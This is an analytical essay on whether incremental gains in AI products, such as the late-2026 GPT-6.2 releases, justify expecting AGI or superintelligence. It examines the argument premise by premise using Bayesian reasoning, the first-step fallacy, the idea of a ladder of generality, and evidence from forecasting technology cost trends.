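# Do steady gains in AI products justify expecting far greater AI capabilities?

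## The argument from product gains, step by step

AI companies sell systems that write, program, search and calculate, and they replace them with better ones every few months. Many people, inside and outside the companies, take this steady improvement as a reason to expect machines that match humans at intellectual work in general, and later machines that far exceed them. Others answer that better products are weak evidence for such distant capabilities, and that anyone who predicts them has to make the case. The inference from product gains to these capabilities has several steps, and people who reject it often disagree with different ones.

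A release from late 2026 shows what an ordinary improvement looks like. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eleven weeks after the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks from fewer output tokens (the units of text developers pay for). According to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the old one on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the standard price per token by 20%. The smaller model in the same release, GPT-6.2 Sol, roughly equalled September's flagship on a general index compiled by the outside firm Artificial Analysis. It cost $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for the flagship, according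 to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the distant claim at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that "on our current trajectory" the first forms of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, also quotes him as saying that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive could, and that data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. Altman acknowledged that this was an extraordinary claim and might be wrong, according to the summary in Digital Watch Observatory's *Keynote-Sam Altman*.

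Nobody knows how many 5.2-point gains on a test of office assignments it would take to produce a machine that outperforms every executive, or whether any number would be enough. In Altman's sentence, the only link between such gains and such a machine is the phrase "on our current trajectory."

### What the terms mean

An incremental product gain is a measurable improvement in an AI product over its predecessor, in ability, reliability, price or sales. In the November release, Astra's 5.2 points are a gain in ability. Sol's result is mostly an improvement in price, since customers could already buy that level of performance in September and now pay about a sixth as much.

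The price of AI work can fall a long way without AI becoming able to do anything new. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips and more efficient methods cut the computing cost of a given piece of AI work to a quarter or less each year. If the cost kept falling fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They expect this to make AI work of today's quality a cheap commodity, and they point out that it could happen even if the most advanced systems made no further breakthroughs. Someone could therefore predict prices correctly for a decade and learn little about superintelligence. But cheaper computing also pays for larger training runs and for more copies of a model working together, and Genewein and colleagues think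 either might produce abilities that no present system has.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they describe it as a goal that may come within reach in the next decade or sooner. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he personally believes OpenAI has already reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Brockman and Genewein and colleagues may well disagree about what current systems can do, but part of the difference could be in how demanding their definitions of AGI are.

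The term "transformative AI" describes a system's effect, whatever its design. *Forecasting transformative AI*, by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. Karnofsky has in mind one kind of system, which he calls PASTA, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. An AGI at the level of the median human might fall short of this, for example if running it cost more than employing a person, or if scientific progress depends on people well above the median.

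Definitions of superintelligence vary the most. At the low end, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes "superhuman AI" to mean systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The DeepMind threshold, from Genewein and colleagues, is far higher. They compare the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence reliably does better than such a group on virtually any task, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and give it the problem. On this scheme, a machine that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

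Forecasts differ partly because forecasters use different thresholds. Two people could agree about the speed of progress and still name dates many years apart if one means Grace's threshold and the other means DeepMind's. Altman's comparison with company executives suggests a threshold nearer to Grace's, though he applied it to superintelligence "at some point on its development curve" and did not say what the "early versions" would be able to do.

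### The argument in five steps

Written out, the inference runs as follows, with the conclusion as the fifth step.

1. AI products have improved and are still improving.
2. Research spending will sustain the improvement.
3. The improvements lie on a path that leads to the distant capability.
4. Nothing stops the path short of that capability.
5. So people should expect the capability.

The first premise has the most evidence behind it. OpenAI's test results call for some caution because the company is reporting on its own products, but rivals and outside testers also report gains. Mynavi News reports that by mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. All three scored higher than the September flagship, which was at about 57. It is harder to establish what such scores measure, but even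 someone with serious doubts about them can accept that the products got better.

The second premise consists of two predictions, that investment will continue and that it will keep producing improvement. Genewein and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Over the past decade, the computing power that a dollar buys grew about 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware about 2.5 times a year, while more efficient algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better methods, by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. The factor of 2.5 depends directly on how much investors are willing to spend. If spending stayed level, the yearly multiple would drop to about 4.5, assuming that the other two trends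 continued.

The third premise is about ability, and effective compute is only an input to it. In the same report, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how growth in compute translates into ability. If each equal step in ability takes many times more computing than the step before, exponential growth in computing yields only steady, linear progress. If ability grows in proportion to computing, it grows exponentially too. They allow for either, "or anything in-between".

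The argument also assumes that ability forms a single scale, with today's products on it and superintelligence further up. The DeepMind report bases such a scale on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. On that measure, AGI and superintelligence are points on a continuum. But the present way of building AI may not move very far along it, and the report in effect concedes this. It lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more scale, large collectives of AI agents, AI that helps to build better AI, and a change of paradigm. The argument from product gains could therefore fail even if its conclusion is true. If only a change of paradigm worked, superintelligence could still arrive, but the yearly improvement of today's products would have been little help in predicting when.

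The fourth premise is about obstacles and is easily confused with the third. Even if present methods would produce superintelligence given enough computing and data, energy, money or data could run out first. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence. They argue that computers have advantages that brains lack and that grow with computing power. Operators can speed a program up, enlarge its working memory and copy it exactly, along with everything it has learned. This is a good argument against a ceiling at exactly the human level, but a weaker one for placing the ceiling above the level of tens of thousands of experts. The same researchers note that frictions in finite natural systems usually turn fast growth into an S-shaped curve, and they say it is unknown when AI's growth would slow in this way.

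The argument needs all of its premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who is certain of the first premise and gives the second, third and fourth an 80% chance each, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about a 51% chance that all of them hold. That is still high for such a large claim, but well below the confidence with which people often state the conclusion.

### Three conclusions of different strength

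"Expect" in the fifth step is ambiguous. A person who accepts the argument may conclude that the capability is possible, that it will probably come some day, or that it will probably come by a given date. The first conclusion requires only that nothing rules the capability out in principle. The second also requires assuming that people will keep trying for long enough and that effort can overcome the obstacles. The third requires an estimate of how much work remains and how fast it is going.

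Karnofsky separated these in his 2021 forecast. He gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. From the same evidence, he therefore thought its arrival probable by 2100, about as likely as not by 2060 and, if "more than 10%" means not much more, improbable by 2036. Reading "10% by 2036" as a prediction that it will arrive by 2036 makes his claim far stronger than it was.

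In his speech, Altman gives evidence for one conclusion but draws another. To show how striking the past year had been, he said that AI systems had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and deriving new results in theoretical physics, as Outlook Business' *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside in data centres* reports. If true, this is strong evidence that machines can do some work that used to require years of specialist training, which makes superintelligence more plausible. But it isn't enough to establish his timeline of "a couple of years". For that, one would also need to know how far research mathematics is from running a company better than anyone alive, and how quickly AI is closing that gap. Fast progress in mathematics should somewhat raise one's estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives soon,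 but a listener can accept everything Altman said about mathematics and still consistently doubt his date.

### How much a gain should change the estimate

Probability theory has a standard way to say how far evidence should move a belief. The prior is the probability one gives to a claim before considering the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them most simply in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

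posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20%, for instance, is odds of 1 to 4, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises those odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of two-thirds. Karnofsky gives both probabilities for 2100. He takes the 20% from another report, which estimated the chance of AGI from little more than how long and how hard people have tried to build it, and the two-thirds is his own estimate for transformative AI. If one treats the two targets as the same, the more specific evidence about AI must have a likelihood ratio of 8 to justify moving from the first estimate to the second.

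The rule also shows why real product gains can be weak evidence that superintelligence is near. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to make Astra cheaper and better whether superintelligence is three years away or a hundred. An ordinary upgrade is therefore about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it barely changes the odds. A result that would be surprising if superintelligence were a century away is stronger evidence, and much of the disagreement about AI progress is over which results qualify.

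That dispute has three main sides. Extrapolators, including Altman, project recent trends forward and expect the second, third and fourth premises to hold unless something intervenes. A second group denies that there is a common path, so today's products, however good they get, may be progress towards something else. This group accuses the extrapolators of the first-step fallacy. A third group argues that the burden of proof lies with those who make a claim as large as Altman's, and that nobody else has to accept or refute it until they produce evidence to match. Karnofsky reports that this was his first reaction to forecasts of transformative AI. He later interpreted the reaction as a statement about priors, with "too wild" meaning that the claim starts out very improbable on some simple way of looking at the matter. After trying several such ways, he concluded that the starting probability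 was not as low as he had felt it to be.

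## Whether today's gains lie on the path to the distant goal

The third premise of the argument from product gains is that today's improvements lie on a path to the distant capability. Sam Harris, an author and neuroscientist, makes a general case for it in which the speed of progress doesn't matter. In his 2016 talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he said that anyone who doubts superintelligent AI has to find fault with one of three assumptions.

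Harris first assumes that intelligence is information processing in a physical system. Brains are made of atoms and think flexibly about many subjects, so matter can do this when arranged properly. He also assumes that people will keep improving their machines. He argues that intelligence is too valuable to give up on, and that only something like a nuclear war or an asteroid impact could stop the work for good. Finally, he assumes that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. He imagines a line with a chicken on it, then an ordinary person, then the mathematician John von Neumann, and thinks the line very probably runs far past von Neumann. If all three assumptions are right, progress need not be exponential as long as people keep going, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone", as TED's transcript has it.

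### A series that rises forever and stops short

Someone can accept all three assumptions and still reject the conclusion, because a thing can improve forever without improving very much. Consider the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, in which each step covers half of the remaining distance to 1. After n steps it stands at

1 − 1/2ⁿ

This number rises at every step but never reaches 1. If a machine's ability followed the series, one step a year, and the best human stood at 2 on the same scale, the machine would improve every year forever without getting halfway to the best human's level.

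Gains can shrink at every step and still add up to more than any given number. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does this, but slowly. It passes 2 at the fourth term and 10 only at the 12,367th. If progress followed this series at one term a year, Harris would be right that the machine gets there, but it could take too long to matter to anyone alive today. His argument needs a guarantee about the size of the steps. If every step adds at least some fixed amount, a finite number of steps covers any finite distance, and "just keep going" is enough. Harris doesn't argue for such a minimum.

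The philosopher David Chalmers acknowledges this gap in *The Singularity* (2010), in a related argument about machines that design better machines. He considers a case where a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation would be smarter than the last, but even an infinite sequence of them would end only about 21% above the starting point.

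Chalmers adds that such arguments depend on how one measures intelligence, since an argument that works on one scale can fail on a rescaled version of it. For example, if the numbers in the bounded series are the share of answers a product gets right, they can never pass 100%, yet the product's error rate halves every year, and a customer may value each halving highly. Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* asks whether a slightly higher percentage than last year's is meaningful progress. Neither measure shows how far the product is from doing a different and harder job, which is a problem for the third premise.

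Harris reasonably replies that the counterexample works only if there is a ceiling below the target, and nothing suggests a ceiling at the human level. Chalmers agrees that human brains are unlikely to be close to the limits of what is physically possible. He also sees little initial plausibility in the idea that humans happen to be at a limit, or that their ability to create intelligence stops at exactly their own level. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should in principle be able to produce it faster.

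This reply works better against the claim that intelligence itself has a ceiling than against the claim that a particular method has one. The existence of brains proves that some physical process leads to human-level intelligence, but not that the process AI companies now use can do so.

Harris could answer that "keep going" includes changing methods, so that when one stalls, people will find another. But then the assumption that people will keep improving their machines becomes a much larger claim about human ingenuity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has doubts about it. Brooks raises the possibility that humans, like dolphins and gorillas, fall below the threshold of intelligence needed to build a human-level machine. He leans towards a milder view, that the task is simply very hard and will take a hundred years or more of concerted effort. (Scott Alexander's argument that new paradigms tend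 to arrive when old ones run out belongs with the extrapolation of trends.)

Once the argument allows for changes of method, it also stops depending on today's products. Harris gave his talk more than six years before ChatGPT came out, and it would have been about as persuasive in 1966. It supports the conclusion that superintelligence is possible, and perhaps that it will come some day. Harris says that pointing to a date 50 or 100 years away doesn't rebut his argument. That's fair, but for the same reason, no one can use his argument to judge whether a better version of Astra is a step toward superintelligence.

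### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating an early success as proof that one is on a path to full success. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term, most fully in a 2012 paper on the history of such fallacies. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus describing it as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

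Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four common fallacies about AI, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators welcomed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the beginning of an AI revolution. IBM later made a similar claim for its Watson system, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was called a step towards general intelligence. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term AGI became popular among computer scientists who thought that projects like Deep Blue had distracted the field from broadly capable machines.

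The objection has a weak form, that early success doesn't guarantee final success, and a strong form, that early success is no progress towards the goal at all. People often defend the weak form and then draw conclusions from the strong one.

The weak form is correct, and Mitchell recounts many historical examples. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. These systems worked in the situations the rules covered but failed elsewhere, because the specialists also relied on common sense they had never thought to write down. Neural networks of the same period did well on simple examples, but researchers could not scale them up to complex problems.

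But the weak form still allows early success to count as evidence. Its strength depends on how often dead ends also start well. Suppose someone gives a method a 20% chance of leading to AGI, and every method that leads there shows early success. Seeing early success then raises the estimate to 33% if half of all dead ends show it too (a likelihood ratio of 2), but only to just under 22% if nine in ten do. Chalmers describes a long series of methods whose pioneers made optimistic predictions and were then disappointed, and he notes that many of these predictions weren't obviously unreasonable at the time. This suggests that early success is common among dead ends, so one more case of it should move an estimate only a little.

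Sceptics can also be wrong about where an early advance will lead, even when they have good evidence. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple learning machine, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such perceptrons could solve only a very limited range of problems, and funding for AI fell sharply in the following years. Yet the perceptron turned out to be a rudimentary precursor of the deep neural networks that now recognise images and write text, though the next steps took about half a century and needed larger datasets, faster chips and better training methods.

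### Whether there has been no progress at all

The strong form is harder to defend. To say that a monkey in a tree has made no progress towards the Moon, you have to know where the Moon is and roughly what it takes to get there. Nobody knows the equivalent about general intelligence, so the claim that language models have made no progress towards it is also a large one, and needs evidence just as Altman's does.

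Dreyfus's reasons for his claim fit older AI better than today's. He argued against the idea that the mind follows rules for manipulating symbols, which is how most AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s worked. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might still be a mechanical system that relies on processes below the level of symbols, as neural networks do. If brains work that way, his argument gives no reason to think a machine can't. So an argument that expert systems were on the wrong path doesn't automatically apply to GPT-6.2.

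*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the strong form more specifically. It says AGI requires solving six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them.

Today's gains may not have brought AI closer to continual learning. A person picks up new skills while working, whereas the standard language model stays fixed between training runs, apart from notes it can store and reread. But AI has clearly made progress on generalization. In 1997, Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else. A current language model can translate a letter, find a bug and explain a tax form without a separate system for each. It's debatable how far this ability extends and how much of it is recall of the training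 data, but it is still more general than anything available in 1997.

Mitchell's paper lists carrying on a conversation, making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded pavement among the things that are easy for people but have proved hardest for machines. Within two years, machines were holding fluent conversations with millions of people. Her more cautious claim, that the path to human-level AI is less clear than the steady advance in narrow areas, still holds up reasonably well. Researchers still disagree about whether machines are close to having common sense, even though many people once assumed that conversation would be a reliable sign of it.

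### Telling a tree from a rocket

The monkey climbing a tree to reach the Moon does gain height, and height also measures how far it has left to go. But better monkeys and taller trees would add only some metres, because no tree can grow tall enough to reach the Moon.

Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. He uses the idea to argue that once there is a human-level AI, a more-than-human AI will follow soon after. Biological reproduction isn't extendible in his sense, because it produces human-level intelligence but people can't easily improve it to produce greater intelligence. Brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in detail on a computer, isn't clearly extendible either. A more accurate emulation is more like the original person, and after a certain point accuracy doesn't make it smarter. Chalmers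 thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since people can usually improve a program or a learning process after it first works.

Today's AI is mostly machine learning, so this seems to support the third premise. But Chalmers's argument starts from a method that has already produced human-level AI. Applying it to present products assumes that the same kind of improvement will bring them to that level. In 2010 he thought that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

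Early rocketry shows how little the height reached at first can reveal. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres in 1926, which is lower than many monkeys climb. An observer who compared heights would have backed the monkey. What set the rocket apart was a theory of how it could go further. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the basic equation in 1903:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

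Here Δv is the speed that a rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀/m₁ is its mass with fuel divided by its mass without. Because of the logarithm, each equal gain in speed multiplies the required mass ratio by the same factor, so the fuel needed rises steeply. The equation still let engineers work out what a trip to the Moon would take, decades before anyone could make one.

AI developers have no comparable equation relating computing power to intelligence. Mitchell quotes Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who described current work as "not a science but a kind of alchemy". She also quotes Brooks on how the lack of a theory can mislead researchers. In his view, steady growth in computer power kept improving results, and researchers took the improvement as a sign that their basic approach was right. A limited method can therefore look as if it can be extended for a long time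 while chips keep getting faster.

Extendibility also depends on the ability in question. Chess programs were extendible in chess, going from weak play to far beyond any human, but they stayed useless at everything else. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, account for this by classifying AI systems separately by performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). A product gain can improve one without changing the other, which is a problem for the picture of a single line running from a chicken to von Neumann and beyond.

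Chalmers makes a related point in a version of his argument that avoids the word "intelligence". He starts with a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can build still better programmers. He then asks whether a capacity that people care about would rise with it, and finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. The two capacities need to rise together in only one type of system, not in every possible machine. But someone has to show that such a system exists, and a correlation between abilities in humans isn't enough to show that.

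### The ladder of generality

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", a picture that fits between Harris's open road and Dreyfus's tree. On each higher rung, people can get computers to do new tasks with less programming work. Engineers had to rewire some early computers for each new job until stored programs made this unnecessary. Machine learning later let developers supply examples instead of writing rules. With today's pretrained models, a request in ordinary English is often enough.

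In this picture, each rung is real progress, contrary to the strong form of the first-step objection, but nobody knows how many rungs are left. A climber in fog who has reached the seventh rung can't tell whether the ladder has eight rungs or twenty. The climb so far would have been the same on either ladder, so reaching the seventh rung is no evidence for one over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1). To tell which ladder it is, the climber would need to know something about the top.

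The ladder also distinguishes improvement within a rung from a move to the next. In May 2025, AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* discussed o3, an OpenAI model that had learned to search the web and use tools while reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a much more competent future system with the same design. It always finds the right page, however obscure, and if someone asks it to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and wins. They think engineering and further training could produce this system without any scientific breakthrough, and that it might well meet some definitions of AGI. But it still couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it. Products could therefore improve for years within this rung without any progress on that problem.

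They have since come to think the goal is further away. In September 2025, AI as Normal Technology reported that many more fundamental research problems remained than the two had realised. It suggested that AI researchers might be particularly bad at finding new paradigms, partly because they herd around popular ideas and ignore others. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, concludes that progress involves slow, messy human work that nobody can speed up just by buying more chips.

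The ladder metaphor has two weaknesses. It implies that progress has a single direction and a top, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't think superintelligence is that top, since they consider it incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. It also implies that each rung needs its own invention. Someone more optimistic could reply that the last few rungs came largely from doing similar things with much more data and computing power, and that the next few may too. This wouldn't trouble Kapoor and Narayanan much. They expect AI to change the economy slowly even if its abilities keep advancing fast, and they explicitly deny that their view depends on progress stalling.

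### Who thinks present methods are enough

About three-quarters of the researchers who answered one large survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the US, published the survey in March 2025.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known proponent of this view. In 2023 he called large language models an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He still holds that view, and he left Meta to start a company that works on a different approach. He is well placed to judge the method because he spent years promoting self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, before it became standard for language models. In an interview published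 as *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he describes the transformer, the design behind these models, as stacks of associative memory modules.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall and that AI would need to combine it with explicit reasoning over symbols. Products have improved greatly since then, so he was wrong if he meant that useful progress would end. He has maintained that the systems remain unreliable and that more scale won't fix this.

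François Chollet, a software engineer who created a widely used deep-learning library, has shifted his view further. His *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (2023) listed unreliability among the limitations of language models, at a time when GPT-4 was outscoring most human students on exams. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, makes the broader point that deep-learning models are large curves fitted to data and, in *The future of AI*, that they struggle to adapt to novelty. But in December 2024, after o3 did well on a set of puzzles he had designed to test adaptation to novelty, Chollet wrote that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not, though he did not call it AGI.

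Leaders of AI companies mostly disagree. A slide in Chollet's 2023 talk quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AGI "at the level of a generally well-educated human" was two to three years away. By September 2026, Brockman was saying that OpenAI had already reached AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s, which Mitchell cites as an example of overconfidence. His forecast now looks respectable under a lenient definition of AGI but too early under a demanding one.

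These opinions are hard to combine. Company leaders have a lot of money at stake, and AI as Normal Technology notes that they have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI. LeCun has a rival approach to promote. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes every year. The language models that LeCun criticised in 2023 mostly predicted text. By 2025, developers had trained o3 to search and use tools well through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If AGI arrives in ten years through several more additions of this size, both camps will say they were right. The survey is probably the best evidence, since few of the respondents had as much at stake. But it is an opinion poll about a question that nobody knows how to answer, and it predates a year and a half of fast progress.

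### What would show a shared path

A more direct approach is to look for transfer, where learning one thing makes a system better at something else it wasn't trained to do. If practice in programming also makes a model better at planning a laboratory experiment, the two abilities probably draw on something in common, and gains in the first are evidence about the second. Practice in chess that improves only chess provides no such evidence about other abilities. Mitchell regards transfer as fundamental to human learning, but in 2021 she called it an open problem for machines. She also pointed out that a system can pass a test by a shortcut, such as exploiting a statistical quirk in the questions, without having the skill the test is named for.

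Ordinary product releases are poor evidence of transfer. When a new model scores better at both programming and law, one skill may have helped the other, or the company may have trained the model on more programs and more legal documents. To tell these apart, a developer could train two copies of the same model and give one extra programming practice that contains no legal material. If that copy then did better at law than the other, that would be transfer. If twice as much practice helped more, and the benefit reached tasks further and further from programming, the case for a shared path would be strong.

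Outsiders usually can't check how new a task is to a system. In May 2026, Google said that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, replied that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples online. The agents might have copied existing code or relied on patterns memorised in training. Google hadn't released the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues accepted that agents can now work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. That is a real gain, but it would be stronger evidence of progress towards the distant goal if the task had no public solution.

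Whether a general assistant works well in unfamiliar settings would be a broader test. According to comments on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said that he would change his view if such an assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Working out of the box matters because developers can make almost any product work in a given office if they spend long enough adapting it. An assistant that needs months of such work in every new workplace has learned a series of separate jobs. If it needs less help in each new workplace than in the one before, even when the work has little in common, it is learning something that carries over.

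## How far ahead a trend can be projected

The fourth premise is that, if today's products are on a path to superintelligence, nothing will stop progress before it gets there. People usually defend this premise by pointing to a trend and asking why it should end now. The strength of this defense depends on how trends in technology usually behave, which researchers have studied for products more ordinary than AI.

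### What the records of 53 technologies show

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. From every possible past date, they forecast each technology's later costs using the six most recent years of data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

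Their model generalises Moore's law, the prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Every technology improves exponentially, at its own speed and with random shocks:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in that logarithm, so it is negative for a technology that gets cheaper, and nₜ is the year's random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After a bad year the cost doesn't return to an old trend line. The next year's progress starts from wherever the cost has ended up, so shocks accumulate and forecasts get worse the further ahead they go. Farmer and Lafond worked out how much worse:

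E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The left side is the expected squared error of the forecast, in units of K, the typical size of a yearly shock. The horizon is τ years, and m is the number of past yearly changes available to the forecaster. The first term in the brackets, τ, comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift, since a small error in the yearly rate adds up over time. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K as well, and is close to 1 unless the record is short.

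For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt. Two years ahead, the term in brackets is 2 + 4/33, or 2.12, and the whole right side is 2.26. Multiplying the square root of that, 1.50, by K gives a typical error of 0.23 in the logarithm, or a factor of about 1.25 in the price. The central forecast is therefore $0.67, with a typical range of $0.54 to $0.84. Twenty years ahead, the term in brackets is 20 + 400/33, or 32.1, and the typical error is a factor of 2.4. The central forecast is $0.11, with a range from about $0.05 to $0.27. This forecast is much less precise but still useful, because even the top of its range is a third of the 2013 price.

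A longer record reduces the error, but only up to a point. With 5 past changes instead of 33, the typical 20-year error would be a factor of about 8. With an endless record, it would still be a factor of about 2, because nobody can foresee the shocks. Uncertainty about the trend itself and uncertainty from the shocks are equal when the projection covers as many years as the record. In longer projections, uncertainty about the trend is greater.

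Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs, errors in the tests grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. This correction raises the 20-year factor for solar panels from 2.4 to a little over 3. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up by Lafond and co-authors, found that forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made so far did only slightly better than forecasts based on the date alone.

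This is good evidence for extrapolation. Someone who knew only the past prices of polystyrene could have made a decent forecast of its future price, and a sceptic who predicted an end to every trend would usually have done worse.

However, the sample leaves out some cases a sceptic would want to see. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They applied their test to each technology's whole record, so one that got cheaper for some years and then stalled could have failed the test and been dropped too.

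Most of the 53 technologies improved far more slowly than AI, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are harder to predict. The fastest in their data was DNA sequencing, with a drift of −0.84. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, which corresponds to a drift of about −1.39. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to the relation between drift and K. If those curves extend to AI, a ten-year forecast based on ten years of past data would typically be off by a factor of 26 on one curve and about 230 on the other. Even with the smaller error, a $1 billion job forecast to cost just under $1,000 after ten years could easily end up costing $25,000 or less than $40. This rough calculation goes well outside the range of the data, but it suggests that steeper trends need wider error bars.

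### Why nobody can see the bend coming

Every exponential trend eventually levels off into an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, because nothing physical grows forever. People often raise this as an objection to exponential forecasts, but it only counts against a forecast if one knows when the levelling-off will start, and the early part of a sigmoid contains almost no information about that.

The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

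growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. While y is small compared with L, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is practically exponential. Take two processes that both stand at 1 and share the same k, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. The first grows at 0.99k and the second at 0.999k, a difference of less than 1%, which even slight noise in the data would hide. When both have reached 50, the rates are 0.5k and 0.95k, and anyone can tell them apart. By then the first process is already halfway to its ceiling.

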